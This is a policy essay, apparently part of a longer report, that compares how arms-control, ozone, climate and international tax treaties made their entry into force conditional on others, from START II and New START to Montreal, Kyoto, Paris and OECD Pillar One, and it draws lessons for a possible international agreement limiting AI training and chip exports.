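The US Senate approved START II on 26 January 1996. Russia's lower house, the Duma, delayed for four more years, partly in protest at NATO's expansion and American actions in Iraq and Kosovo. On the eve of the Duma's vote in April 2000, the Carnegie Endowment (2000) expected the deputies to make ratification depend on the 1997 agreements, which it thought the Senate was "all but certain" to reject. It concluded that full implementation was unlikely.

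The Duma attached the condition that START II could not enter into force until the United States approved the ABM agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Russian law, in a translation by the Acronym Institute, also treated American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for Russia to leave START II.

The Duma had been able to hold up START II, and now 34 of the 100 senators could do the same by voting against the ABM agreements. Many Republicans wanted missile defences and believed the ABM Treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. Some of them supported START II, but they could not bring it into force without also endorsing the ABM Treaty, which they wanted to end.

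The Heritage Foundation's *Accept No Russian Conditions to Start II Treaty* urged the Senate to approve the START II extension on its merits and take up the ABM agreements separately. Separating them was a reasonable way to legislate, but it could not satisfy Russia's condition. President Bill Clinton knew he lacked the votes and never submitted the package, so the Senate blocked START II without holding a vote.

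In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and Russia announced the next day that START II no longer bound it. A month earlier, President George W. Bush and President Vladimir Putin had signed a short treaty to reduce deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, fewer than START II allowed. But the new treaty had no inspections of its own and no ban on multiple-warhead missiles, which Russia still deploys.

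Russia's condition on START I had also involved a second treaty, but the governments that had to meet the condition wanted that treaty to succeed. START II, by contrast, depended on senators who opposed the ABM Treaty. A cap on AI training that took effect only after an agreement on chip exports could run into the same problem as START II, because people who did not object to the cap could block it by rejecting the export agreement.

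### New START loses its inspectors

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The two presidents extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, the most it allowed.

Verification stopped well before the limits ended. Inspections ceased in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the numerical caps. The following month a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test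 info with US, opens drills*, 2023).

In response, the United States withheld its own data and notifications during 2023 and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. Neither side used the other's conduct as a reason to abandon the caps. But confidence in the numbers declined, and by early 2025 US officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, though they could not be certain.

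### Putin's offer

On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia would keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not restore inspections. Trump told a reporter in October that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Trump called New START a bad deal that Russia was "grossly violating" in substance and said he wanted a modernised treaty instead. Thomas DiNanno, his undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that a bilateral treaty was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He pointed to Russia's tactical weapons, which New START did not cover, and to China's growing arsenal.

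China had more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The United States and Russia each have about 4,000, and China refuses three-way reductions because of that difference. Russia says that if China must join, Britain and France should too. Each government's demand is defensible, since a country that must deter two rivals has reason to care about both. But together the demands mean that five states must agree instead of two, and any of them can refuse.

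A one-year extension would have left time to pursue the wider treaty. Its main drawback was that the United States would have had to delay adding weapons to deter China and Russia together, while relying on a Russian promise that inspectors could not check.

### After the treaty

Russia's foreign ministry at first said Russia no longer considered itself bound. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament Russia would keep to the caps only as long as the United States stayed within them, as The Moscow Times reported in *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits if U.S. Does* (2026). American and Russian negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal arrangement for at least six months. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said any extension would have to be formal, and Trump rejected an informal one.

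Lavrov's condition may already have failed. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. Fourteen American submarines each have four launch tubes that the Navy closed under New START, according to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. The United States had 662 deployed missiles and bombers in 2023, when it last published its numbers. If the rest of the force has not changed, reopening and filling the tubes on ten submarines would add 40 missiles and bring the total above 700. Russian satellite images may show a submarine being loaded, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside each missile, which can hold up to eight.

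The US Air Force has said it is ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and return all its B-52 bombers to nuclear duty. Because the United States and Russia both keep warheads in storage, either could expand its deployed force much faster than it could build new missiles.

Six months after the expiry, a source told Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives. In September, Peskov said negotiations should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time, as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

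Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no negotiations on arms reductions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. By early December Lavrov doubted that even a return to the old arrangements would be useful. According to Kommersant, he told the Doha Forum that Russia had to reassess the situation, including France's plans to extend its nuclear deterrence to other European countries.

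Some older, more modest agreements have outlasted the limits. The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). The paper suggests that China could join such arrangements, and that all three countries might later voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept because it is unlikely to reach 700 even with every launcher loaded. For the same reason, the limit would do little to slow the Chinese build-up, which the United States cites as its reason for refusing a treaty with Russia alone.

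## The ozone and climate treaties: thresholds set by share of emissions

Dozens of states pollute the atmosphere, so two governments have seldom been able to solve an environmental problem of this kind by themselves. Three major treaties took effect only once states responsible for a set share of the pollution had joined. A single state's power to block one of these treaties depended on the percentage required and on which other states had already refused to join. The ozone treaty took effect on the first day its text allowed. The Kyoto Protocol took effect more than seven years after it was adopted, and the Paris Agreement took less than one year.

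### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics, could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed to limit their production and consumption of five CFCs and three halons, which are used to fight fires. They would halve the amounts for the CFCs by 1998 and freeze those for the halons.

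The protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states representing two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*. It took effect on that date. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives 1986 consumption for 20 countries and regions. The United States accounted for about 32% of their total, the European Community for 30% and Japan for 12%. Neither the United States nor the Community had the third needed to block the treaty alone, but either could have blocked it together with Japan.

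China's share was 4% and India's 0.2%, so the treaty could take effect without them. But *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) reports that forecasters expected the two countries to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. Because the threshold was based on past consumption, it brought in the states that had caused most of the damage, and the treaty needed another way to attract states likely to cause damage later.

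One method was to restrict trade with non-parties. Under the original text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force. From 1993, developing countries that joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and later amendments extended this ban to all parties. The parties also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing them from non-parties. They had to consider doing the same for products made with the chemicals but not containing them. A non-party could be exempted from the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it was complying with the limits.

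The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* allowed developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year to delay the cuts by ten years if they stayed below that level. The original treaty also committed its parties to help these countries with alternatives, but it didn't specify how much help or who would pay.

### How trade restrictions change the choice to join

Without the trade restrictions, a state could have stayed out, benefited from other states' cuts, and sold CFCs to countries that were closing their own factories. The restrictions took away those customers. They also hurt non-parties that made no CFCs, because they would lose their imports altogether while parties could phase the chemicals out.

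In the earlier ten-state example, each state that adopts a limit loses 3, and every state, including the adopter, gains 1. Suppose that members also stop trading in certain goods with non-members, and that each side loses 0.5 for every trading partner lost. If three other states have joined, a fourth gets −2 by joining and 1.5 by staying out, because most of its trading partners are still outside. If all nine others have joined, the last state gets 7 by joining and 4.5 by staying out. Joining becomes the better choice once seven others have joined.

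With the restrictions in place, each new member can give other states more reason to join, rather than less. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) describes this as participation changing from a strategic substitute to a strategic complement. The OECD describes the same process as an accelerator, since the markets open to non-parties shrink as the treaty grows.

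The first few members would still lose trade with everyone else. A threshold for entry into force can solve this problem. If neither the limits nor the trade restrictions start until eight of the ten states have ratified, early ratifiers lose nothing while they wait for the others, and once the eight are bound, the last two gain by joining. The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with a threshold in roughly this way.

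The members must be willing to impose the restrictions, which reduce their own trade too. This is easier when few states remain outside. By 1997 only 24 states had not joined the protocol. They had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. No state had formally challenged the restrictions under world trade rules.

### Trade, money or cheap substitutes

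All 198 states and organisations that could be expected to join the Montreal Protocol have done so. The trade restrictions probably contributed, but the treaty also offered funding and time to comply, and industry found substitutes faster than it had predicted.

South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the best evidence that the trade restrictions worked. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching to other chemicals were much higher than the aid it could expect. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets.

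Much of that threat came from a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, which never took effect. Factories used CFCs as solvents to clean electronic components, and the solvents left no detectable trace in the finished goods. In 1993 an expert panel advised the parties that the drawbacks of restricting such products would outweigh the benefits, and the parties dropped the idea. South Korea had already joined by then. A restriction can evidently influence exporters before anyone knows whether it is feasible, although a government that had waited another year would have had less to fear.

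The same restrictions did not bring China and India into the treaty. When the parties began negotiating a revision in 1989, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among the treaty's developing countries. China and India could make CFCs themselves, and DeSombre points out that producers outside the treaty could have formed their own trading bloc. This corresponds to the stage in the ten-state example when too many partners are still outside for a state to benefit from joining.

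China and India said they would join only if richer countries provided enough money. In London in 1990, the parties met this condition by creating the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of complying, with a budget of $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million to cover China and India. China joined at once, and India and Brazil followed in 1992. The rich countries could meet the condition by paying, without persuading anyone else to act.

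Cheap substitutes explain less of the original agreement than people often assume. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Many of the substitutes then sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. Companies invested in them because the treaty guaranteed that CFC users would have to buy something else. A US tax also raised the price of CFCs from 1990, and by the mid-1990s many ozone-depleting chemicals cost three times what they would have without it.

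The substitutes for CFCs mattered more for the states that joined later. By 1988 DuPont and the telephone company AT&T were offering competitively priced substitutes for some uses, and electronics firms often found cleaning methods that were cheaper than CFCs. Lower costs made it easier for states to join and comply, but the treaty and the national laws behind it had helped lower those costs. American producers also had a commercial motive to support a treaty, since they expected strict regulation at home and wanted foreign competitors to face it too.

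The OECD concluded that nobody can separate the contribution of each factor, but the order of events permits a rough judgement. The trade restrictions were in the text from 1987, and the largest developing countries stayed out until the fund existed. Once they joined, few markets were left for countries that still refused. So money probably brought in the states that could have sustained an alternative market, and the trade restrictions made it costly for most of the others to stay out. Some negotiators told Duncan Brack, who studied the protocol's trade rules, that the restrictions were mainly meant to maximise participation, while others saw that as a side effect of keeping factories from moving to non-parties.

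### What the delays and exemptions cost

The ten-year delay gave developing countries time to increase their consumption before their limits began. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled, while the European Community's fell by 88%. The treaty allowed these increases, and because the later freeze was based on average consumption in 1995–97, a country that consumed more in those years got a higher ceiling.

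The fund added to the temptation, because it would eventually pay to close plants. In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting one halon factory while China was building others. The fund's governing committee restricted such payments, and had already ruled that it would not pay to convert or close plants built after August 1995. An AI agreement that gave late developers a grace period, or paid companies to retire chips, would need a similar cut-off date from the start.

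The different deadlines also contributed to a black market. Factories in some countries could still legally make CFCs after other countries had banned them, and smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal to trade. Illegal trade reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s. At some US ports, CFCs were the second most valuable smuggled good, after narcotics. DeSombre expected the market to shrink as old car air conditioners wore out. AI chip smuggling would last longer if the chips' owners kept wanting more of them.

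A two-thirds majority of the protocol's parties can adjust the deadlines for chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party six months after notification, including those that voted against it. At first the majority also had to represent half of world consumption. Since the London revision it has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The parties used adjustments to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into an almost complete phase-out in developed countries by the end of 1995. A fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve, so an AI treaty might need a similar procedure for tightening its limits. But a state that joined on condition that its rival accepted a particular limit may not want other states to be able to change it.

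### The Kigali Amendment's separate threshold

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to reduce them too. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017) contains separate conditions for the limits and for the trade restrictions. The limits needed 20 ratifications and could take effect on 1 January 2019. The rules on trade with non-parties needed 70 and cannot take effect before 1 January 2033.

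The higher number fits the ten-state example. If only 20 states had banned trade in HFCs with everyone else, they might have suffered more than the outsiders. An outsider has more to lose when 70 states impose the ban. The long delay gives states time to ratify before they face any penalty and gives exporters time to prepare.

The amendment met its first condition in November 2017. It had 169 parties in November 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025), and Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify in August 2026, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The 70 ratifications needed for the trade restrictions are in place, and only the start date remains. Most of the world joined while those restrictions were still years away. The restrictions may still have influenced governments, which knew they were coming, but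 immediate penalties were clearly unnecessary. It helped that the parties already had a fund and a treaty that had worked for 27 years.

A state that belongs to the Montreal Protocol but has not accepted the HFC limits will count as a non-party for trade in HFCs. The amended *Article 4* (Ozone Secretariat) defines a non-party separately for each chemical. Without this rule, a state could keep all the trade benefits of membership while refusing every new limit. An AI agreement that restricted chip exports to non-parties, as the proposed US-China halt would, might need the same rule if its members added limits over time.

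### Kyoto: how Russia came to hold a veto

In December 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required industrialised countries, but not developing ones, to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. The protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The negotiators fixed each country's share using figures reported before the protocol was adopted, which left little room for dispute about whether the threshold had been met.

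The United States had the largest share, 36.1%. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without new commitments by developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

Without the United States, 63.9% remained, only 8.9 percentage points more than the protocol needed. The table shows what further refusals would have done.

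| Industrialised countries that stay out | Share that remains | Enough for 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (36.1%) | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan (8.5%) | 55.4% | Yes, narrowly |
| United States and Australia (2.1%) | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia (17.4%) | 46.5% | No |

Before the United States refused to ratify, Russia could not have blocked the treaty alone, because the other states accounted for 82.6% of the emissions counted. After the refusal, Russia could block it, as could the European Union's members acting together, but they were the treaty's main supporters. When Australia also refused in June 2002, Japan's share became large enough to block the treaty too, but Japan had just ratified. A threshold based on share of emissions can thus give a state an unintended veto through other states' decisions.

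The 1990 baseline exaggerated Russia's importance because Russian industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2005, Russia's emissions were almost 29% below their 1990 level. Shares of AI computing capacity can change much faster than emissions do. If a treaty used shares from a fixed year, a state could keep a veto after its importance had declined, while a state that had since built many data centres might have no veto. A threshold based on current capacity would avoid this but would encourage disputes about how much capacity each state has.

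Russia obtained a good deal for its ratification:

- Its limit was its 1990 emissions, which it could meet without doing anything. It could sell the unused allowance, which critics called "hot air", to countries that were over their limits.
- In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.
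- In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). President Putin said the same day that Russia would move faster towards ratifying Kyoto.

The American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer of Russia's surplus emission allowances and so reduced their value, which may be one reason Russia wanted something else in return for ratifying. The protocol had the required 55 states by May 2002, but it did not meet the emissions threshold until Russia ratified two and a half years later, in November 2004. It took effect on 16 February 2005.

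Japan and Canada had also used their position. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that once the United States had pulled out, both insisted on generous credit for forests and other "sinks" as a condition of ratifying. They worried that industries would move to countries with no limits. Together they accounted for 11.8% of the 1990 emissions, so the protocol could not have taken effect if both had refused. The concessions raised participation but reduced what the treaty would achieve.

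The threshold also did nothing to make members comply after the treaty took effect. Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. In 2005 its emissions were about 25% above that level, and the government had stopped trying to meet the target. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011.

For comparison, Barrett describes a dispute over steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The WTO ruled against them, and the European Union then prepared its own tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, chosen with the next presidential election in mind. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Kyoto's members had no comparable threat to use against Canada, or against the United States for staying out.

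Barrett doubts that trade restrictions could have been added to Kyoto as easily as to the ozone treaty. Nearly every product causes some greenhouse-gas emissions, and two identical goods can cause very different amounts. If the restrictions were severe enough to work, governments might not carry them out, and others might not accept them as legitimate. The ozone negotiators had to deal with only a few manufactured chemicals. AI chips are closer to CFCs than to carbon dioxide, because a few companies make them and customs officers can identify them. However, the services they provide can cross borders over a network.

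### Paris: a quick start for weaker duties

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 used the same two numbers, 55 states and 55%, but applied the percentage to the whole world's greenhouse-gas emissions, so developing countries' emissions counted toward the threshold. In the figures used for the agreement, China had about 20% of emissions, the United States 18% and Russia 7.5%. To block the agreement, countries with more than 45% of emissions would have had to refuse to join. No single country had close to that share, and even China and the United States together would have needed a third large emitter.

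On 3 September 2016, President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping formally brought the United States and China into the Paris Agreement at a ceremony in Hangzhou. Neither country's acceptance legally depended on the other's, but by acting at the same time, each avoided criticism at home for moving first. Together they accounted for 38% of world emissions. Other governments quickly followed, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016.

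| | Condition for entry into force | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 11 states and two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto | 55 states and 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris | 55 states and 55% of world greenhouse-gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
| Kigali, limits | 20 states | October 2016 | January 2019 |
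| Kigali, trade rules | 70 states | October 2016 | January 2033 |

Paris was easier to join because it required less. Each state chooses its own target. It must announce the target, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. Obama could therefore accept the agreement on his own authority, without the two-thirds Senate vote that Kyoto had no hope of winning. Barrett had made a similar point about the 1992 climate convention, which almost every state joined and none violated, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

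The agreement also took effect quickly because supporters wanted it in force before the US presidential election. This was partly because a party could not give notice to leave until three years after entry into force, and would then have to wait another year. Donald Trump won the election four days after the agreement took effect. He announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a party until 4 November 2020. It rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, this time after only the one-year notice period. The agreement stayed in force for the other parties both times.

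The Hangzhou ceremony is an encouraging precedent for a joint start by the two leading AI powers, because neither had to go first. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a burdensome limit, because each had chosen its own climate target and neither could send inspectors to check the other's power stations. Simultaneous signatures would not have been enough if their legislatures had had to approve binding cuts.

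### The European Union's offer of 30%

In 2007 the European Union made a conditional commitment with an unconditional minimum. It promised to cut its emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020 whatever others did. It offered to cut them to 30% below that level if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

Barrett recounts that European governments had tried something like it twice before. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on condition that the other members of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the same one. It dropped the tax when they refused. Before Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others would match it, and settled for 8% when they would not.

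"Comparable" was hard to define. By 2005 emissions in the EU's 27 member states were almost 8% below the 1990 level, largely because heavy industry had collapsed in the former communist countries, while American emissions had risen by 16%. To reach 30% below 1990, the EU would have had to cut its 2005 emissions by about 24% and the United States by about 40%, so identical targets would have required quite different efforts. In 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive, suggested comparing countries by income, emissions per unit of output, past reductions and population growth. Each measure favoured some countries over others, and other governments had not agreed with the EU on how to combine them.

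The EU itself decided whether its condition had been met. Under its climate laws of 2009, the Commission was to assess any new international agreement and propose the changes needed for a higher target, which the European Parliament and the member governments would then have to pass. A foreign government that wanted the EU to add the extra ten percentage points could not know in advance what would be enough. Even if it did enough, a group of reluctant EU members could still have blocked the increase.

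Their decision was never really tested. The Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 ended without a binding agreement, and countries chose their own pledges. The United States offered to cut emissions to about 17% below their 2005 level, or only 3% to 4% below 1990. The EU concluded that its condition was unmet. The higher target also had opponents within the EU, above all Poland, which depended on coal. In 2010 the Commission reported that the recession had made a 30% cut cheaper than it had expected, but the member governments still did not adopt one.

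The EU's emissions in 2020 were about 31% below the 1990 level (for the 27 members without Britain). The pandemic contributed to the drop, since emissions in 2019 were only about 24% below that level. The EU thus came close to doing unconditionally what it had offered to do if others acted, which suggests that it might have given up little by accepting the higher target from the start.

In 2008 Barrett found the record of such offers discouraging, and the outcome at Copenhagen gave him no reason to change his mind. Three European offers had failed to draw a matching commitment. Three cases are too few for statistics, and the same side made the offer each time, so they do not prove that conditional pledges never work. Unconditional pledges did no better in the same period. After a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in world emissions by 2005, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg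 each promised to make that cut themselves, but none of them did.

A likelier explanation is that the offer was too small. The additional ten points came to a little over half a billion tonnes of emissions a year, or roughly 1% of the world total. In return, the United States would have had to transform much of its economy, and most of the benefit would have gone to other countries. A matching offer between two states with most of the world's advanced AI capacity would be worth far more to each of them, because each mainly fears the other. Such an offer would still need a clearer test than "comparable efforts".

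Australia promised to cut its emissions by 5% from the 2000 level by 2020, or by 15% or 25% if other countries did enough. In 2014 the Climate Change Authority, an independent body that advises the government, concluded that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met. The government, which was then trying to abolish the authority, kept the target at 5%.

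## The global tax agreement: national taxes to be withdrawn when a treaty takes effect

In a tax agreement of October 2021, governments that taxed digital services promised to withdraw those taxes once a treaty on taxing large multinational companies took effect. This trigger was much clearer than the European Union's condition of "comparable" climate cuts by other states, because the EU never settled what would count as comparable. The treaty has never opened for signature, and most of the taxes are still in place. The same agreement included a 15% minimum tax that needed no treaty, and dozens of states now collect it.

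In talks hosted by the OECD, 136 governments reached the agreement. Under most tax treaties, a state may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. An online platform can therefore earn large sums from French advertisers and owe France little tax. In 2019 France introduced a *digital services tax*, which takes 3% of a company's French revenue from certain online services. It applies to companies with more than €25 million of such revenue in France and €750 million worldwide (Jacobs, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*, 2026). Most companies that large are American, so the US government considers such taxes discriminatory.

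Under Pillar One of the agreement, states would replace these taxes with a shared right to tax the largest multinationals where their customers are. This right would cover a quarter of a company's profit above 10% of its revenue, divided among the countries where it sells. If a company made a profit of €30 billion on revenue of €100 billion, the excess would be €20 billion, and its customers' countries could tax €5 billion of it. The countries that now tax those profits would have to give relief so that the company did not pay twice.

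### Who had to move first

In HM Treasury's *Joint statement* (2021), Britain, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United States set out their disagreement over timing. The European governments wanted to keep their taxes until Pillar One took effect, while the United States wanted them withdrawn at once. The Europeans had reason to fear that withdrawing the taxes first would lose them revenue and their best means of pressing the US Senate to ratify. The United States had reason to fear that American companies would go on paying if the treaty was delayed.

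The six governments agreed that the taxes could stay but companies would later get back part of what they had paid. Suppose a company paid €100 million in digital tax over the two years before Pillar One began, and its first annual bill under Pillar One was €20 million. At that rate, it would have owed €40 million under Pillar One for those two years, so it could subtract the other €60 million from its future Pillar One bills. In return, the United States dropped its plans for tariffs. USTR, the US trade office, said it would end suspended duties on goods from the five European countries, and it made the same agreement with Turkey a month later.

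A company could use the credit only against Pillar One tax, so if the treaty failed, the European governments would keep the whole €100 million. The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, warned in 2021 that the digital taxes could then remain indefinitely and the credit would be worthless.

### The points rule

The OECD published the text of *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* in October 2023. Under Article 48, the treaty can take effect only after at least 30 states, together holding at least 600 points, have ratified it. Each jurisdiction's points reflect its share of the parent companies of the multinationals covered. Only 18 jurisdictions have points. The total should be 1,000, but the published figures add up to 999, presumably because of rounding.

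The United States has 486 points. All the others together have 513, which is 87 too few.

| Who stays out | Points that remain | Enough for 600? |
|---|---|---|
| China and Hong Kong (182) | 817 | Yes |
| Every jurisdiction with points except the United States, China and Hong Kong (331) | 668 | Yes, if enough states without points ratify |
| United States (486) | 513 | No |

In practice, the United States was the only state that could block the convention by itself, although the convention has no list of required states like the test ban's 44. A threshold of 500 points would have removed the American veto, but the treaty would not have been very useful without the United States. Nearly half the companies covered are American, and existing US tax treaties generally protect them from the new tax. The convention would override those treaties only between its own parties, so the United States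 had to join before other states could tax much of the profit they wanted to share.

After the threshold was met, the ratifying states would still have had to meet and choose a date for the treaty to take effect. That decision needed a majority of them, again holding at least 600 points, so the United States could have ratified the treaty and still kept it from starting. A second vote like this makes early ratification safer for a cautious state, but it also gives the state with the veto another chance to delay.

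A party could withdraw from the convention after five years, and if the remaining parties then had fewer than 550 points, the convention would end for everyone. An American withdrawal would have ended it, since the others have at most 513 points in total. A similar clause in an AI agreement would release a state that had joined only because its rival did, but it would also let the rival end the agreement for all the other members.

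Once the convention was in force, the parties would have updated the points periodically to follow changes in where companies were based. Until then the points were fixed, as the emission shares were under Kyoto.

### How the taxes would have ended

An annex to the convention lists nine taxes to be withdrawn: two in India and one each in Austria, France, Italy, Spain, Tunisia, Turkey and Britain. Each would have ended on the first 1 January at least six months after the convention took effect for that state. If the convention had taken effect for France on 1 March 2025, the French tax would have ended on 1 January 2026.

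A party that kept a listed tax, or adopted a new one of the same kind, would have lost its share of the Pillar One profits. To decide whether a new tax was of that kind, the parties would first have sought a consensus without the state imposing it or any state that had complained. If they failed, a panel of seven parties would have made a recommendation, which would have stood unless a majority of all the parties voted for the opposite result. A state therefore couldn't have blocked a finding against it with the support of only a few allies. An AI treaty might use a similar procedure for disputed training runs, but these would raise much harder questions of fact than the wording of a tax law. The procedure would also have to be faster than the one for taxes, which was designed to take about a year.

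### The treaty stalls

Governments had expected to open the convention for signature in 2022 and put it into effect in 2023, according to the agreement's text in OECD (2022). They promised to impose no new digital taxes until the convention took effect or 2023 ended, whichever came first.

In July 2023, 138 states agreed to extend this standstill through 2024. But Tax Journal (2023) reports that the extension applied only if at least 30 jurisdictions, home to at least 60% of the parent companies covered, signed the convention by the end of 2023. The convention had not opened for signature by then, so the condition could not be met. When the OECD published the text that October, Brazil, Colombia and India still had objections, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. India, for example, opposed the five-year wait before a party could withdraw.

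The larger obstacle was in the United States, where ratification would need two-thirds of the Senate, according to OECD Pillars, a website that follows the agreement. The United States and the five European countries extended their own bargain by only a few months, to the middle of 2024. In January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump took the United States out of the Pillar One talks, according to Interfax.

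The clear trigger had the advantage that nobody could claim the condition had been met. It also put pressure on the right state, because American companies would keep paying the digital taxes for as long as the United States refused to ratify. The pressure failed because the US government could threaten tariffs instead.

### Tariffs instead of a treaty

Tariff threats have worked against some countries. Canada, which had refused to extend the standstill, passed a digital services tax in 2024. It dropped the tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. India also abolished both its digital taxes while trying to improve trade relations with the United States.

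Tariff threats have worked less well in Europe. On 26 June 2026 Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on "any and all Goods" from any country that imposed a digital services tax, and said it would override existing trade agreements, according to WCBI's *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026). The EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States the day before, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron had already refused to scrap the French tax, and French lawmakers had proposed doubling it to 6%. Britain was still collecting its 2% tax, according to Ingham's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (2026).

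Trump may also have found it hard to act "immediately". In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. The law he now relies on, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, requires an investigation, public comment and a hearing (law firm Hunton, *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). In July he announced an investigation of the EU's treatment of American technology companies. On 25 November his government proposed a tariff of up to 15% on EU goods, but this concerned industrial overcapacity, not digital taxes.

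That same week, European leaders discussed an EU-wide digital tax. The European Commission had proposed one in 2018 and shelved it to give the OECD talks a chance, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. António Costa, the president of the European Council, has revived the idea to help fund the EU budget. The rate would be 3%, and he hopes for an agreement in 2027, according to Playtech.ro's *Europa ar pune o nouă taxă pe Google, Meta și Amazon*. France, Denmark, Spain and Italy support the tax, but every member state must agree, and Ireland is firmly opposed.

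### A minimum tax that needed no treaty

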